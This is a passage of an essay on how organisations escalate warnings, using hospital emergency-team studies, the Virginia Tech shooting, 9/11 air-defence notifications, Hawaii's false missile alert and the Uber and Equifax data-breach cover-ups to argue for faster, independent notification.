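The criteria were also weak. In its review of the trial, *Evaluating processes of care and outcomes of children in hospital (EPOCH)* notes that fewer than half of the patients admitted urgently to intensive care had met them. As a rough estimate, if 50% of these patients met the criteria and staff called the team for 30% of those, the criteria led to a call for at most 15% of all urgent admissions. Calling for every patient who met the criteria would have raised that share to 50%, while criteria that identified every patient would have raised it only to 30% if staff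 still called at the same rate.

Some patients got help even when nobody called the team. The EPOCH protocol also reports that about 90% of patients who met the criteria were referred to intensive care staff in both groups of hospitals, and concludes that the criteria added little to normal practice. The trial may also have been too small. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* says that 23 hospitals were too few to detect a benefit reliably because hospitals varied so much. The result doesn't seem to have turned the hospitals against the teams. All 12 in the team group still had one in 2007, and five of the 11 others had introduced one by 2005.

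A later study, *Multi-Tiered Observation and Response Charts* (2015), looked at charts with three levels of response: a nurse's review, a review by a wider team and an emergency call. Of the 3,440 readings or observations that crossed a threshold, 1,058 required no call because the threshold had been modified for that patient. Staff made no call in 72.2% of the remaining 2,382 cases.

| Level of response | Times a trigger occurred | Threshold modified for the patient | No call, among the rest |
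|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 2,330 | 26.8% | 77.5% |
| Wider team | 825 | 38.1% | 64.8% |
| Emergency call | 285 | 42.1% | 40% |

Staff were more likely to call in more severe cases. They failed to call in 79.9% of the unmodified cases with systolic blood pressure between 90 and 100, and in 39% of those with systolic pressure below 90, which is still a high failure rate for the most urgent level.

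By contrast, staff called for help all four times they recorded being "worried". This is weaker evidence for judgement than it looks, because a nurse who worries and decides not to call may never write the worry down. An important advantage of measured triggers is that anyone can later check whether a low blood pressure reading led to a call.

### What gets people to call

Preparation seems to help. The surgery study covers a single hospital that spent 12 months preparing its staff, three times as long as the MERIT hospitals. It recorded 48.7 team calls per 1,000 patients, 5.6 times the MERIT rate, and lower long-term mortality after the hospital introduced the team. But its patients had all undergone major surgery and were probably sicker than the average MERIT patient, so some of the extra calls would have happened anyway. The study also had no randomised comparison, so it is hard to attribute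 the whole fall in deaths to the team.

Higher call rates mean more work for the response team. *Designing a more efficient, effective and safe Medical Emergency Team (MET) service* reports 144 calls per 1,000 admissions at one hospital, where the daily average rose from 11 in 2012 to 14.5 in 2014. Low blood pressure alone accounted for 30.9% of the patients, and "serious concern" alone for 3.8%. Almost all the workload therefore came from the listed signs, so removing the judgement trigger would have saved little work.

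It is also hard to tell how many of these calls are false alarms. Sørensen and Petersen (2015), in *Performance of the efferent limb of a rapid response system*, followed patients at a Danish hospital for 24 hours after each call. Among patients without existing limits on their treatment, 32% of calls led to a transfer to intensive care and 53% left the patient on the ward. More than half of those who stayed no longer met the calling criteria a day later. Some would have recovered anyway, but others presumably improved because the team came, so a call that doesn't end in intensive care may still have been worth making.

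Another way to get more calls is to let more people make them. *Using Medical Emergency Teams to detect preventable adverse events* describes an Ottawa hospital where any member of staff may call the team at any hour. The team receives more than 40 calls per 1,000 admissions, and more than 70% of admissions to intensive care follow a team call. The study has no comparison group, so open access may not be the cause of these figures. But it does show that a hospital can let junior staff call the team without receiving anywhere near 144 calls per 1,000 admissions.

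In some places, patients and families can start the call. Hospitals in England have been introducing Martha's Rule since 2024, which lets patients and families ask for an urgent review by a different medical team. The rule is named after Martha Mills, a 13-year-old who died of sepsis in 2021 after doctors failed to act on her family's concerns. Relatives often know what is normal for the patient, may sit at the bedside for hours and have no career in the hospital to protect. They are less able than staff to judge whether a change is dangerous, so a hospital should expect some unnecessary calls and have someone experienced answer the calls.

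### Who should hold the trigger

In both fields, people are most likely to neglect the mild triggers. The 13 late or missing nuclear declarations were all in the lower two classes, and ward staff skipped the nurse's review far more often than the emergency call. A precise threshold doesn't prevent this if staff privately apply a higher one. When audits show that staff ignore a threshold four times out of five, the people responsible for it should find out whether the missing calls mattered. If they did, the call needs to be easier to make and somebody needs to check that it happens; otherwise, the threshold is set at the wrong level.

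Nuclear plants and hospitals differ more over who may act. A plant gives one person the duty to declare, so nobody can assume a colleague will do it. The Ottawa hospital gives everyone the right to call, which protects patients when the person in charge has misread the situation, as the operators at Three Mile Island did. An order can require one named person to start it when a reading crosses the threshold, and also let anyone start it on judgement. Fields with few reliable gauges, such as AI development, will have to rely heavily on the second rule.

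The power to change a threshold should be controlled at least as carefully as the power to act on it. A nuclear plant must follow a formal process to change its thresholds, and needs the NRC's approval to replace the whole scheme. On the wards with tiered charts, by contrast, modified thresholds removed 42.1% of the most urgent triggers. Many of those changes were surely sensible, since some patients' normal readings would be alarming in anyone else. But a clinician tired of being called could make the same change, so a second person should be notified whenever someone relaxes an urgent threshold.

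## When being told turns into being asked

A notification order can start on time and still stall at its second or third step, because someone who only needed to be told the news ends up deciding whether it goes any further. For example, the campus police phone a vice president to report a shooting, then wait to hear what the vice president wants to do. The vice president calls a meeting. The students still haven't been warned, though nobody has refused to warn them and everyone involved may think the warning is being handled.

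A notice becomes a sign-off when the next step has to wait for the person notified to respond. Whether it has to wait depends on what staff can actually do as well as on the written plan. If a police chief has authority to send an alert but no password for the alert system, the chief needs the sign-off of whoever has the password. Habit can also create a sign-off, if junior staff tend to end their reports by asking what to do next.

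Official investigators have reconstructed three of these delays almost minute by minute.

### Virginia Tech, 2007

On 16 April 2007, a student at Virginia Tech fatally shot two people in a dormitory. Nearly two and a half hours later, he killed 30 more in Norris Hall, a classroom building. The fullest account of the morning is TriData's *Mass Shootings at Virginia Tech* (2009), a corrected edition of the report by the state governor's review panel. The Policy Group in the timeline below consisted of the university's president, nine vice presidents and support staff.

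| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:24 | A campus police officer finds two students shot in a dormitory room |
| 7:30 | A housekeeper tells a member of the Policy Group |
| 7:40 | The campus police chief hears by phone |
| 7:57 | The chief gets through to the executive vice president's office |
| 8:05 | At least two Policy Group members tell their families |
| 8:11 | The chief speaks to the president |
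| 8:25 | The Policy Group meets |
| 8:40 | A Policy Group member tells the governor's office |
| 8:50 | The group starts writing a message to the campus |
| 9:05 | The second class period begins |
| 9:26 | The university emails students and staff |
| About 9:40 | The gunman opens fire in Norris Hall |

The email went out two hours after the police found the victims and about 14 minutes before the second attack. By then, some of the group's families had known about the first attack for 81 minutes, and the governor's office had known for 46. At 8:45, a member of the group wrote to a colleague in the state capital that a gunman was on the loose, adding "This is not releasable yet."

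Virginia Tech had two conflicting policies on who could send a warning. A campus safety document assigned the job to the police, but the emergency plan assigned it to the Policy Group, which did not include the police. Both the police and the group followed the emergency plan because it was the one they knew. Only two officials, both in public relations, had the codes for the alert system. The university guarded the codes partly because students had sent prank messages. The police chief could request an alert but did not, and the president did not ask whether the chief wanted one. The police concentrated on finding the gunman and left the warning to the Policy Group.

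The group had two reasons for caution. The police had wrongly suggested that the likely killer was one victim's boyfriend, who had probably left campus. The group's members also feared another panic like the one the previous August, when the university had warned of an escaped murderer nearby and a misunderstood phone call had then sent armed police charging into the student centre.

They also had no prepared message. They took 36 minutes, including a delay from a technical fault, to write and send fewer than 70 words, though the email system could reach all 36,000 addresses in about four minutes. They mentioned "a shooting incident" but not that anyone had died. Most people in Norris Hall were already in class and never saw the message.

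The review panel concluded that the university could have sent its first message at least an hour earlier. It thought a prompt, clear warning and cancelled classes could have reduced the number of deaths but probably would not have prevented a mass shooting. The gunman was a student, so he would have received the warning too.

The US Department of Education investigated whether Virginia Tech had broken its legal duty to give timely warnings. *Virginia Tech Calls Warnings 'Timely' by 2007 Measure* (Schaffhauser, 2010) reports that the university strongly objected to the preliminary findings. The university's 73-page reply complained of factual errors (Virginia Tech, 2010). According to Inside Higher Ed, the university also denied that the police lacked authority to issue warnings and accused the department of hindsight bias.

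The university is right that one of its policies gave the police authority to send a warning, but they could not send one without the codes. The complaint about hindsight is also partly fair, because the review panel searched 40 years of campus shootings and found no other case in which a killer struck again elsewhere on the same campus. But a warning requires much less certainty than a shutdown, and other people took precautions that morning on the same information. The university's continuing education centre locked its doors at about 8:00. At 8:52 the local schools locked down, and the university's director of government affairs had the president's office locked.

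### 11 September 2001

The hijacking procedure at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, depended on approval from the top. A controller would tell a supervisor, who would pass the news up through managers to a hijack coordinator at headquarters in Washington. The coordinator would ask the Pentagon's command centre for a fighter escort. The command centre would seek approval from the office of the Secretary of Defense, and the order would then go down through the air defence command, NORAD, to the fighter bases. At the 9/11 Commission's *Twelfth Public Hearing* (2004), the head of its staff showed these approvals on what he called a "complicated chart".

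Sending fighters after an airliner reasonably needs approval. Telling the air defenders about a hijacked plane shouldn't need approval, but the procedure sent the news and the request for fighters up the same chain, so the military heard nothing if headquarters didn't act.

The 9/11 Commission's final report gives the times for each of the four planes. NORAD's northeast sector was the military unit that needed the news.

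| Flight | FAA staff suspect a hijacking | The northeast sector hears | Crash | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | 8:25 | 8:38 | 8:46 | 9 minutes |
| United 175 | 8:55 | 9:03 | 9:03 | None |
| American 77 | 9:21 | 9:34, and only that it was missing | 9:37 | None of a hijacking |
| United 93 | 9:34 | 10:07 | 10:03 | None |

None of these notices came down the official chain. The military had nine minutes' notice of American 11 because Boston's control centre, besides reporting upwards, started ringing the military directly at 8:34. It also tried an air base in Atlantic City that no longer had fighters on alert, and reached the northeast sector just before 8:38. New York's centre rang the sector about United 175 as the plane was hitting the World Trade Center. The sector learned that American 77 was missing only because it had rung Washington's control centre about a different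 plane.

FAA managers were sometimes too busy with one hijacking to hear about another. When a New York manager tried to tell the regional managers about United 175, they were discussing a hijacked plane, presumably American 11, and refused to be disturbed.

United 93 is the clearest case of a notice that turned into a request. FAA headquarters knew of the hijacking by 9:34. At about 9:36, Cleveland's control centre asked whether anyone had called the military and offered to ring a nearby base itself. The FAA's national command centre in Herndon, Virginia, replied that people much higher up had to make that decision. At 9:49, Herndon asked headquarters whether to think about launching fighters, and headquarters replied that "everybody just left the room". Officials were still discussing it at 9:53. The plane crashed at 10:03, four minutes before Cleveland's military liaison told the northeast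 sector about the hijacking. A call from Cleveland at 9:36 would have given the military 27 minutes of warning.

More warning might not have saved anyone. The first fighters took off 15 minutes after Boston's call and had no target, because the hijackers had switched off the signal that identifies a plane to controllers. Shooting down an airliner also required an order from the president or the Secretary of Defense, and at 10:10 the fighters over Washington still had instructions not to shoot. But the air defenders could not start looking for a plane they had not been told about.

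Some officials acted before they had permission. When the commander of the northeast sector asked to launch fighters, the general in charge of the region said to go ahead, adding "we'll get authorities later", and then rang NORAD headquarters. At 9:25, the Herndon command centre stopped all take-offs nationwide while executives in Washington were still discussing whether to do so. Once the Pentagon was on fire, Herndon's operations manager ordered every plane in the country to land, and about 4,500 did so safely.

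### Hawaii, 2018

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency management agency falsely warned the whole state that a ballistic missile was on its way. Nicole McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, explained the mistake to the US Senate on behalf of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasters and phone companies. The night supervisor had run a drill during a shift change. The day supervisor had heard about it only minutes before, thought the night shift would handle it, and was not in the room. The recording that began the drill included "exercise" three times, but also "this is not a drill". One officer believed the attack was real and sent the alert to the public.

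That officer was the only person who thought the threat was real. McGinnis told senators that requiring a second officer's sign-off would have prevented the false alert. The problem here was the opposite of the one at Virginia Tech, because one mistaken person could send the alert even if everyone else said nothing.

Correcting the false alert took 38 minutes, although the FCC found that staff realised the mistake very quickly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Alerting*, the agency began cancelling the alert at 8:10. A cancellation stops further copies being sent but doesn't tell people who already have the message that it is false. The agency posted its first denial on social media at 8:20, according to the Benton Institute's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*, which summarises the FCC's final report. The correction did not reach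 people's phones through the alert system until 8:45.

The phone companies had relayed the original alert within seconds, so the technology did not cause the delay. The agency's checklist had no step for correcting a false alert, so staff had to work out what to send, and how, while people were sheltering from a missile. They also consulted FEMA, which runs the national platform that carries the alerts, although they didn't need its permission. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general later concluded, in *FEMA's Oversight of the Integrated Public Alert & Warning System* (2018), that FEMA has only limited responsibility for sending and cancelling state alerts.

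Hawaii is weaker evidence about sign-off than the other two cases, because its staff mainly lacked a plan and no committee delayed them. But the effect was similar, since people look for someone to ask when nobody knows who may act.

### The case for sign-off

False alerts cause harm. McGinnis described widespread panic in Hawaii and warned that such mistakes make people less likely to trust the next alert. At Virginia Tech, the warning in August 2006 helped bring armed police face to face with frightened students. Closing the campus that day also left people stuck in traffic for an hour and a half or waiting at bus stops, where a gunman could easily have found them.

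Messages can also conflict or send people the wrong way. Telling people to stay inside is bad advice if the gunman is in the building, but telling them to get out can also put them in danger. In 1998, two attackers at a school in Jonesboro, Arkansas, planned to set off an alarm and shoot people as they left. Someone with a view of the whole situation is more likely to notice this kind of problem.

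Senior people often have that wider view, but not always. On 11 September, each control centre saw only part of the attack, and headquarters was in the best position to put the parts together. Yet half an hour after American 11 had crashed, Boston's centre heard from headquarters that it was still in the air and passed this on to the military. Fighters took off from Virginia to intercept it. At Virginia Tech, the senior group depended on the police for its facts, and its approval added over an hour but little information.

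Whether a check is worthwhile depends mostly on how long it takes. Suppose that a proposed alert is wrong with probability q and that a false alert does H units of harm. A check catches a share c of wrong alerts but delays every genuine one by t minutes, and each minute of delay does m units of harm. The check is worthwhile if

q × c × H > (1 − q) × t × m.

In an invented example, one alert in five is wrong, a false alert does 40 units of harm, and each minute of delay to a correct alert does 1. A colleague at the next desk catches three quarters of the errors and takes one minute. On average, that check prevents 0.2 × 0.75 × 40 = 6 units of harm and adds 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. A committee that catches every error but takes an hour prevents 8 units and adds 48. The committee is worth consulting only if it answers within ten minutes.

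The model assumes that harm grows steadily with time, whereas an attack may do all its harm in a few minutes. Still, it helps explain how requiring a second signature could be right for Hawaii and requiring a meeting of vice presidents wrong for Virginia Tech. The FCC recommended something close to a second signature, with more than one trained person validating any alert that would affect a large share of the population.

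### Keeping the next step moving

The most direct remedy is to give authority to the lowest level competent to use it. TriData recommended that campus police, as well as administrators, should have the authority and the capability to send an emergency message. A university without a police department should name someone who can decide quickly "without convening a committee". Capability matters as much as authority, so an organisation should check that everyone who may send an alert has a working login and has used it. People who send alerts should also know the limits of their power. An officer who may warn people to stay indoors doesn't necessarily need the power to close the campus.

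Approving messages beforehand lets senior people review them without delaying a warning. A university's president and lawyers can debate the wording of a shooting alert well before anyone needs it, so the officer who sends it only has to fill in the place and time. The message should include the facts people need to protect themselves. At Virginia Tech, those facts were that someone had shot two students and was still at large.

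Every prepared alert needs a prepared correction. Hawaii had a missile warning ready to send but no "all clear". The FCC recommended that agencies write procedures for false alerts and send corrections through the same systems as the original message, since people who got the alert by phone may not be following the agency on social media. A correction should need fewer approvals than an alert, provided someone has confirmed there is no danger. Drills need their own wording. Hawaii's drill used the text of a real alert, and the FCC wanted agencies to separate test systems clearly from live ones.

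Another remedy is to send notices while the work continues, so that senior people can step in but nobody has to wait for them. On 11 September, the general who launched the fighters acted first and rang headquarters straight afterwards. The FAA has since kept a permanent conference line, the Domestic Events Network, which lets control centres, the military and other agencies hear about a problem at the same time.

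Some actions are serious enough to need a sign-off anyway. For these, the rule can be that staff may go ahead if nobody answers within a set time. If the FAA had let control centres ring the military when headquarters hadn't answered within five minutes, Cleveland could have called at 9:41, 22 minutes before United 93 crashed. If Virginia Tech's police could have sent a prepared warning ten minutes after first reaching the executive vice president's office, it would have gone out at 8:07, almost an hour before the second class period. The chief had spent 17 minutes trying to reach that office before getting through, so starting the ten minutes at the first attempt would be safer.

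A default action lets the senior person say no, but only within a time limit. The right limit depends on how quickly harm can spread and how dangerous the action is. Ten minutes may be too long when there is a gunman on campus, while OpenAI has a pause rule with a 30-minute limit. For an irreversible action, such as shooting down a plane, silence should never count as permission.

### What US law now requires of campuses

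The Clery Act, a 1990 law, required universities to give timely warnings of crimes. Congress added a stricter duty in 2008 in response to the Virginia Tech shootings, according to a legal guide from SMU, a university in Texas. The change took effect on 14 August that year, according to NAICU's *HEA*, a summary by the association of private universities.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Institutional security policies and crime statistics* (2019) requires a university to have procedures for notifying the campus immediately once it confirms an emergency that threatens people's health or safety. The university must decide on the alert's content and start the alert "without delay", unless the responsible authorities judge, in their professional opinion, that an alert would interfere with helping a victim or dealing with the emergency. It must also list the job titles of those who confirm the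 emergency, write the message and start the alert, and test its procedures at least once a year. Penalties for failing to give a timely warning are usually in the tens of thousands of dollars, according to SMU's guide.

This rule deals with much of what went wrong in 2007. A university must now make clear who starts an alert, and the rule doesn't list a general fear of panic as a reason to wait. But the duty begins only when the university has confirmed the emergency, so it can still delay by being slow to confirm, as nuclear plants could before 2011. A university can also still name a committee as the responsible authority.

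On 13 November 2022, a gunman killed three University of Virginia students and injured two others on a bus returning from a field trip. The law firm Vinson & Elkins reviewed the response for the university. The Cavalier Daily (2025), the student newspaper, reports that the firm found the response largely consistent with best practice but blamed bureaucratic inefficiencies for delays in the alert system. According to Charlottesville Tomorrow's *Long awaited report on 2022 UVA shooting*, the first alert went out 16 minutes after the first emergency call. Virginia Tech had taken two hours, but the firm still judged 16 minutes too long because most such attacks unfold quickly; the shooting in Norris Hall at Virginia Tech lasted no more than 12 minutes.

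## Executives, lawyers and the communications office

The people at the early steps of a company's notification order often have something to lose by passing the news on, unlike campus police who warn students about a gunman. An executive may have approved the system that failed, a lawyer may expect to defend the company in court, and a press officer's job is to protect its reputation. These people also have good reasons to be told early, so the order has to include them without letting any of them stop the news from going further.

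### The case for telling each group early

A chief executive can spend money, take staff off other work and correct false statements the company has made. *Crisis leadership*, a meta-analysis of more than 30 crises, concludes that chief executives need to speak publicly when the organisation has to revise earlier statements or when people question its integrity. A chief executive who first hears of the problem from a journalist will do this badly. The board also needs early notice, because it is the only body inside the company that can overrule or dismiss the chief executive, and it can't do that if all its information comes from the chief executive.

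Telling staff before the press can help build trust and prepare them to answer customers' questions. Kim's research, described in Marquette Today (2022), found that employees who hear about a crisis from the company first tend to see its leaders as more transparent and trustworthy. But thousands of people won't keep a secret for long, and employees of a listed company could sell their shares before the public hears, so the gap between telling staff and telling the public should be minutes or hours.

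Telling only a few people at first helps because early facts are often wrong, a suspect inside the company could destroy evidence, and an intruder still in the network may be reading staff email. But if that group decides to keep the secret permanently, few people are in a position to object. A group of four can be safe if the order names them in advance, but it is much less safe if the person responsible for the failure picks them during the crisis.

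### Uber, 2016

In 2014 a hacker found a login key in code visible on a public website and used it to download data on tens of thousands of Uber's drivers. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, opened an investigation. In 2015 Uber hired Joseph Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, as its chief security officer, and he helped run its response to the FTC. In the autumn of 2016 hackers got in again by almost the same method. Most of the dates below come from an FBI agent's affidavit in *Summons in a Criminal Case* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2020).

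| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 November 2016 | Sullivan testifies to the FTC about the 2014 breach |
| 14 November | A hacker emails Sullivan, claiming to have copied Uber's database |
| 15 November, about 1:00 a.m. | Sullivan learns that the hackers may have drivers' licence numbers |
| 15 November, 1:28 a.m. | Sullivan texts Travis Kalanick, the chief executive |
| 8 December | Uber pays the hackers $100,000 |
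| 20 December | Sullivan comments on draft answers to the FTC without mentioning the breach |
| 19 April 2017 | Uber asks the FTC to close its investigation |
| September | Sullivan sends a new chief executive a misleading summary |
| 21 November | Uber tells the public and the FTC |

The chief executive heard within about half an hour, but the FTC did not hear until 372 days after the hacker's email. This would still have satisfied a notification order whose last step was to tell the chief executive.

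Uber had a "bug bounty" programme, which paid outside researchers for reporting security flaws. Its nominal limit was $10,000, and its terms excluded anyone who downloaded users' data. In his reply to Sullivan, Kalanick discussed treating the hack as a bounty case and added that "resources can be flexible in order to put this to bed", according to the complaint, as quoted in MPR News' *Former Uber executive charged with paying 'hush money' to conceal massive breach* (2020). Uber then paid the hackers ten times the limit. In return, they signed a contract promising secrecy and falsely stating that they had taken no data. They had taken about 600,000 drivers' licence numbers and some personal information on 57 million users and drivers.

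Sullivan's team had reason to think that he was keeping senior executives informed. Their shared log recorded that "Joe is communicating directly to the A-Team", meaning those executives. But the FBI agent concluded that only Sullivan and Kalanick knew the details at the time. *USA v. Sullivan*, the federal appeals court's opinion on the case (McKeown, 2025), adds that Sullivan told other employees he had informed the general counsel when he had not. The general counsel may have known by April 2017 that some incident had occurred, but the agent found no sign that anyone had explained what the hackers stole.

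As a result, people who knew nothing of the breach misled the FTC on Uber's behalf. Sullivan had read a draft of the April letter and replied, "Letter looks ok to me," even though it praised the company's improved protection of the same data store that the hackers had recently taken data from.

Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, arrived in the autumn of 2017 and asked for a briefing. Sullivan's staff wrote an accurate summary. Sullivan removed the admission that the hackers had taken data, and claimed that Uber had identified them before paying. Khosrowshahi learned the truth, fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach. Bloomberg Government's *Uber's Hidden Data Hack Draws Novel Criminal Charge* reports that the FTC withdrew from a settlement it had negotiated that August. The FTC imposed broader monitoring, and Uber paid $148 million to settle with state attorneys general.

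Uber's year of silence also affected people outside the company. After collecting their money, the two hackers broke into other technology companies. A third person, whom they had not mentioned to Uber, had a separate copy of the data, and one of the hackers did not know whether that person ever deleted it.

In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing a felony. He received three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years’ Probation*. Prosecutors did not charge Kalanick. Axios' *Ex-Uber security chief gets probation for concealing 2016 data breach* (2023) reports that the case was probably the first in which a security executive faced criminal charges for mishandling a breach, and that it split the profession.

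Uber had a duty to inform the FTC, and Sullivan argued on appeal that someone who had told the chief executive could not have caused the company's silence. McKeown rejected this argument because it did not cover everything Sullivan had withheld and had no support in law. Telling the boss therefore does not protect an employee who then helps keep the news from a regulator. The court upheld the convictions in March 2025 and refused a rehearing that November. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to take the case on 29 June 2026 (*Order List*, 2026).

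### Equifax, 2017

Executives at Equifax, one of the largest US credit-reporting companies, were slow to tell each other about a breach, and some of them sold shares in the meantime. The table combines press reports with the dates that Richard Smith, then Equifax's chief executive, gave to Congress.

| Date in 2017 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 July | Equifax discovers the intrusion |
| 31 July | The chief information officer tells Smith about suspicious activity |
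| 1–2 August | Senior executives sell shares |
| 15 August | Smith hears that hackers have probably stolen consumers' personal data |
| 22 August | Smith tells the board's lead director |
| 24–25 August | The full board hears |
| 7 September | Equifax tells the public |

Smith learned of suspicious activity after two days, the full board after nearly four weeks and the public after 40 days. The board had about two weeks to question a plan that executives had been making for most of a month. Some of the delay came from working out what the hackers had taken, which is a reason to report in stages. The lead director could have received a two-line notice on 31 July saying that staff had found an intrusion and did not yet know its extent.

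Three executives, including the chief financial officer, sold $1.8 million of shares, and a fourth also sold some, according to Fortune's *Equifax Board Reviews Executive Stock Sales After Data Breach* (2017). Equifax's share price fell by as much as 37% when it announced the breach, which made the sales look terrible. PYMNTS reports that a special committee of the board held 62 interviews and reviewed more than 55,000 documents. The committee cleared the executives, and CIO Dive notes that Smith also testified that they had not known of the breach. The committee then examined the chief legal officer's role in approving the sales.

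If the committee was right, the four executives did nothing wrong, and earlier notice to them would have made their sales illegal. Whoever approved share sales most needed to know, because that person could have blocked every executive's sales without giving a reason. A notification order for a listed company should therefore freeze executives' trading automatically as soon as staff suspect a serious incident.

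Secrecy did not prevent insider trading either. Equifax told some of the staff preparing its response that they were helping a client with a breach. Jun Ying, the chief information officer of one of its US divisions, guessed that the client was Equifax itself and sold shares for almost $1 million. He later went to prison for four months. Staff working under a cover story need enough detail to do their jobs, which may also be enough for them to work out the truth, and the cover story includes no warning against trading.

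### Two recipients and a way round them

When Sullivan learned of a second breach at Uber, he was responsible for the company's security, had supervised its answers to the FTC and had testified about its security ten days earlier. The news threatened all of that work. Even a capable and generally honest person in that position would be a poor choice to decide who else should be told.

The simplest protection is to send the same first notice to two people at once, so that neither can soften it before the other reads it. If each would bury a damaging notice one time in five, and their reasons are unrelated, both will bury it only one time in 25. The second person adds nothing if the two always bury the same notices.

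The two recipients also need to be independent. Two people at Uber knew the details within an hour, but both cared about the company's reputation. Adding "the legal department" to the list would not have helped much, because Sullivan was also a deputy general counsel and the main author of the false contract was a lawyer assigned to Sullivan's group. Sullivan could have complied without telling anyone outside the security team. The order should name a second person who neither works for the first recipient nor answers for the system that failed, such as the general counsel or the chair of the board's audit committee.

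The second recipient should confirm directly to staff that the notice has arrived. Sullivan's team relied on his word that others knew, and a one-line reply from the general counsel would have been much better evidence. The second recipient should also get the original notice rather than a summary, because Sullivan edited the summary that Khosrowshahi received.

A bypass route is still useful when the problem emerges later. In the affidavit filed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, a witness says Sullivan was told that the contract contained a false statement and replied that the statement would stay. An employee who gets such an answer needs someone else to report to. The order could allow the bypass whenever the usual recipient ran the system involved, made earlier statements that the incident contradicts, stands to gain from delay, or has not confirmed within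 an hour that the notice went further. The employee shouldn't have to prove misconduct first.

Employees will be reluctant to use a bypass route because it amounts to accusing a superior, so an automatic second notice is better than a bypass that somebody has to choose. If every serious incident goes to the audit committee's chair, sending one there accuses nobody. The chair will receive some trivial notices, and one more person will know about each incident, but these drawbacks seem small given the harm that silence did to Uber.

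Neither measure works if everyone on the list wants to hide the problem. If the general counsel and the directors had also wanted to hide the breach, Uber would have needed a list that included someone outside the company.

### Calling the lawyers first

Many companies call a lawyer before almost anyone else. The main reason is legal privilege, which usually stops an opponent in a lawsuit from forcing a company to hand over confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice. US courts also give some protection to documents that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit.

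Privilege protects communications with a lawyer, but not the facts they describe. If an engineer emails a lawyer that hackers copied a database, the other side in a lawsuit may not be able to read the email, but it can still ask the engineer what the hackers copied. Privilege also does not excuse a company from a legal duty to report the breach.

Investigators' reports may not be protected from disclosure in a lawsuit. In 2020 a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over an outside security firm's report on a data breach, although the bank's lawyers had arranged the work. The bank already had a contract with the firm for similar work, and had shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and an accountant. The court decided that the bank would have commissioned much the same report even without a lawsuit. Lawyers could reasonably conclude that they should share the next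 report with fewer people, or not have one written.

In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods argue that lawyers dominate the response to cyber attacks mainly because people believe lawyers can keep the resulting information confidential. They interviewed more than 60 people who deal with such attacks, including lawyers, technical investigators and insurers. Lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements, limited their contact with the client's staff and restricted who could see their conclusions. Some asked for no written report at all. As a result, the engineers who have to repair the system may never read an account of how it failed.

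Interviews are good evidence that these practices exist and of why people adopt them, but weaker evidence of how common the practices are. They also can't show how many later breaches a written report would have prevented.

The lawyers' position is fairly strong from the client's point of view. An investigator's first report is likely to contain guesses, and an opponent may quote a wrong guess in court years later. Engineers who expect this may write less or write vaguely, so some confidentiality can make an investigation more candid. Lawyers also know which authorities the company must inform and when each deadline starts. But these benefits go mainly to the company being sued. Its customers, and other companies with the same weakness, would gain from a fuller account.

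Schwarcz and colleagues propose legal protection for the material an investigation produces, whether or not a lawyer directs it. In exchange, companies would have to disclose specified technical findings. Companies would then have less reason to put lawyers in charge. Until the law changes, a company can run two investigations, which is expensive but gives the engineers their report. After a breach in 2013, the retailer Target had one team investigate for ordinary business purposes and another for its lawyers, and a court largely upheld privilege for the second.

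A notification order can require staff to keep a plain log of what they found, when, and whom they told, and to put requests for legal advice somewhere else. The lawyer receives a notice at the same time as the technical team and can advise on the wording of later messages. The next notice shouldn't depend on the lawyer's agreement, because a careful lawyer with incomplete facts will usually prefer to wait.

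A lawyer can also be a good second recipient. The company's lawyer works for the company, not for any individual executive. Under the American Bar Association's model rules of conduct, a lawyer who knows that an officer is breaking the law in a way likely to seriously harm the company should generally take the matter higher, to the board if necessary. A general counsel is well placed to do that only if someone the chief executive doesn't control can give them the facts.

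### The communications office

Press officers need time to prepare accurate statements and answers to likely questions. Equifax announced its data breach almost six weeks after discovering it, yet demand immediately overwhelmed its website and call centres, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach*. People could not get the information they needed to protect their identities. A company that has to warn 143 million people should tell whoever runs its call centres well before the announcement, even if they are not among the first to be told.

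The risk is that the company starts to decide when to tell people based on how the statement will affect the company. People outside the press office also worry about appearances. Uber's security team wrote its own cover story for the engineers who had to change login keys across the company. The "common story" in the log began, "This investigation does not exist."

*How to tell the crisis* describes the tension between communications staff and lawyers as well established. Crisis managers urge quick and full disclosure, but organisations hesitate because they fear the legal consequences of what a spokesperson says. If both offices have to approve a message, the more cautious one determines when it goes out. A notification order can give both offices a fixed time to comment, after which a named person sends the message with whatever corrections have arrived.

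### Disclosing before someone else does

Crisis communication researchers say an organisation is "stealing thunder" when it reveals its own crisis before anyone else does. The research is encouraging for press officers who favour openness. The blogger Dissent (2016), in *Companies Fare Worse When the Press Exposes Their Problems Before They Do*, summarises studies by Claeys, Cauberghe and Pandelaere in which critical reports did less damage to organisations that had disclosed first. In *Softening the blow* (2013), self-disclosure considerably reduced the effect of bad news on consumers for some companies, apparently because it made them seem more trustworthy, but it made no difference for companies with a good reputation.

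An organisation can benefit from disclosing a problem even before it knows all the facts. Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*, ran six experiments about an invented politician or doctor who had done something wrong. In the main one, 201 Canadian students read that the politician's team had accepted a banned donation, either in a statement from an oversight committee or in the politician's own words. Across all six experiments, the wrongdoer seemed more trustworthy and credible, though not more expert, after explaining why he was confessing or how he had discovered the problem. A company that reports in stages could likewise describe in its first message how it found the breach, even if it is still counting the missing records.

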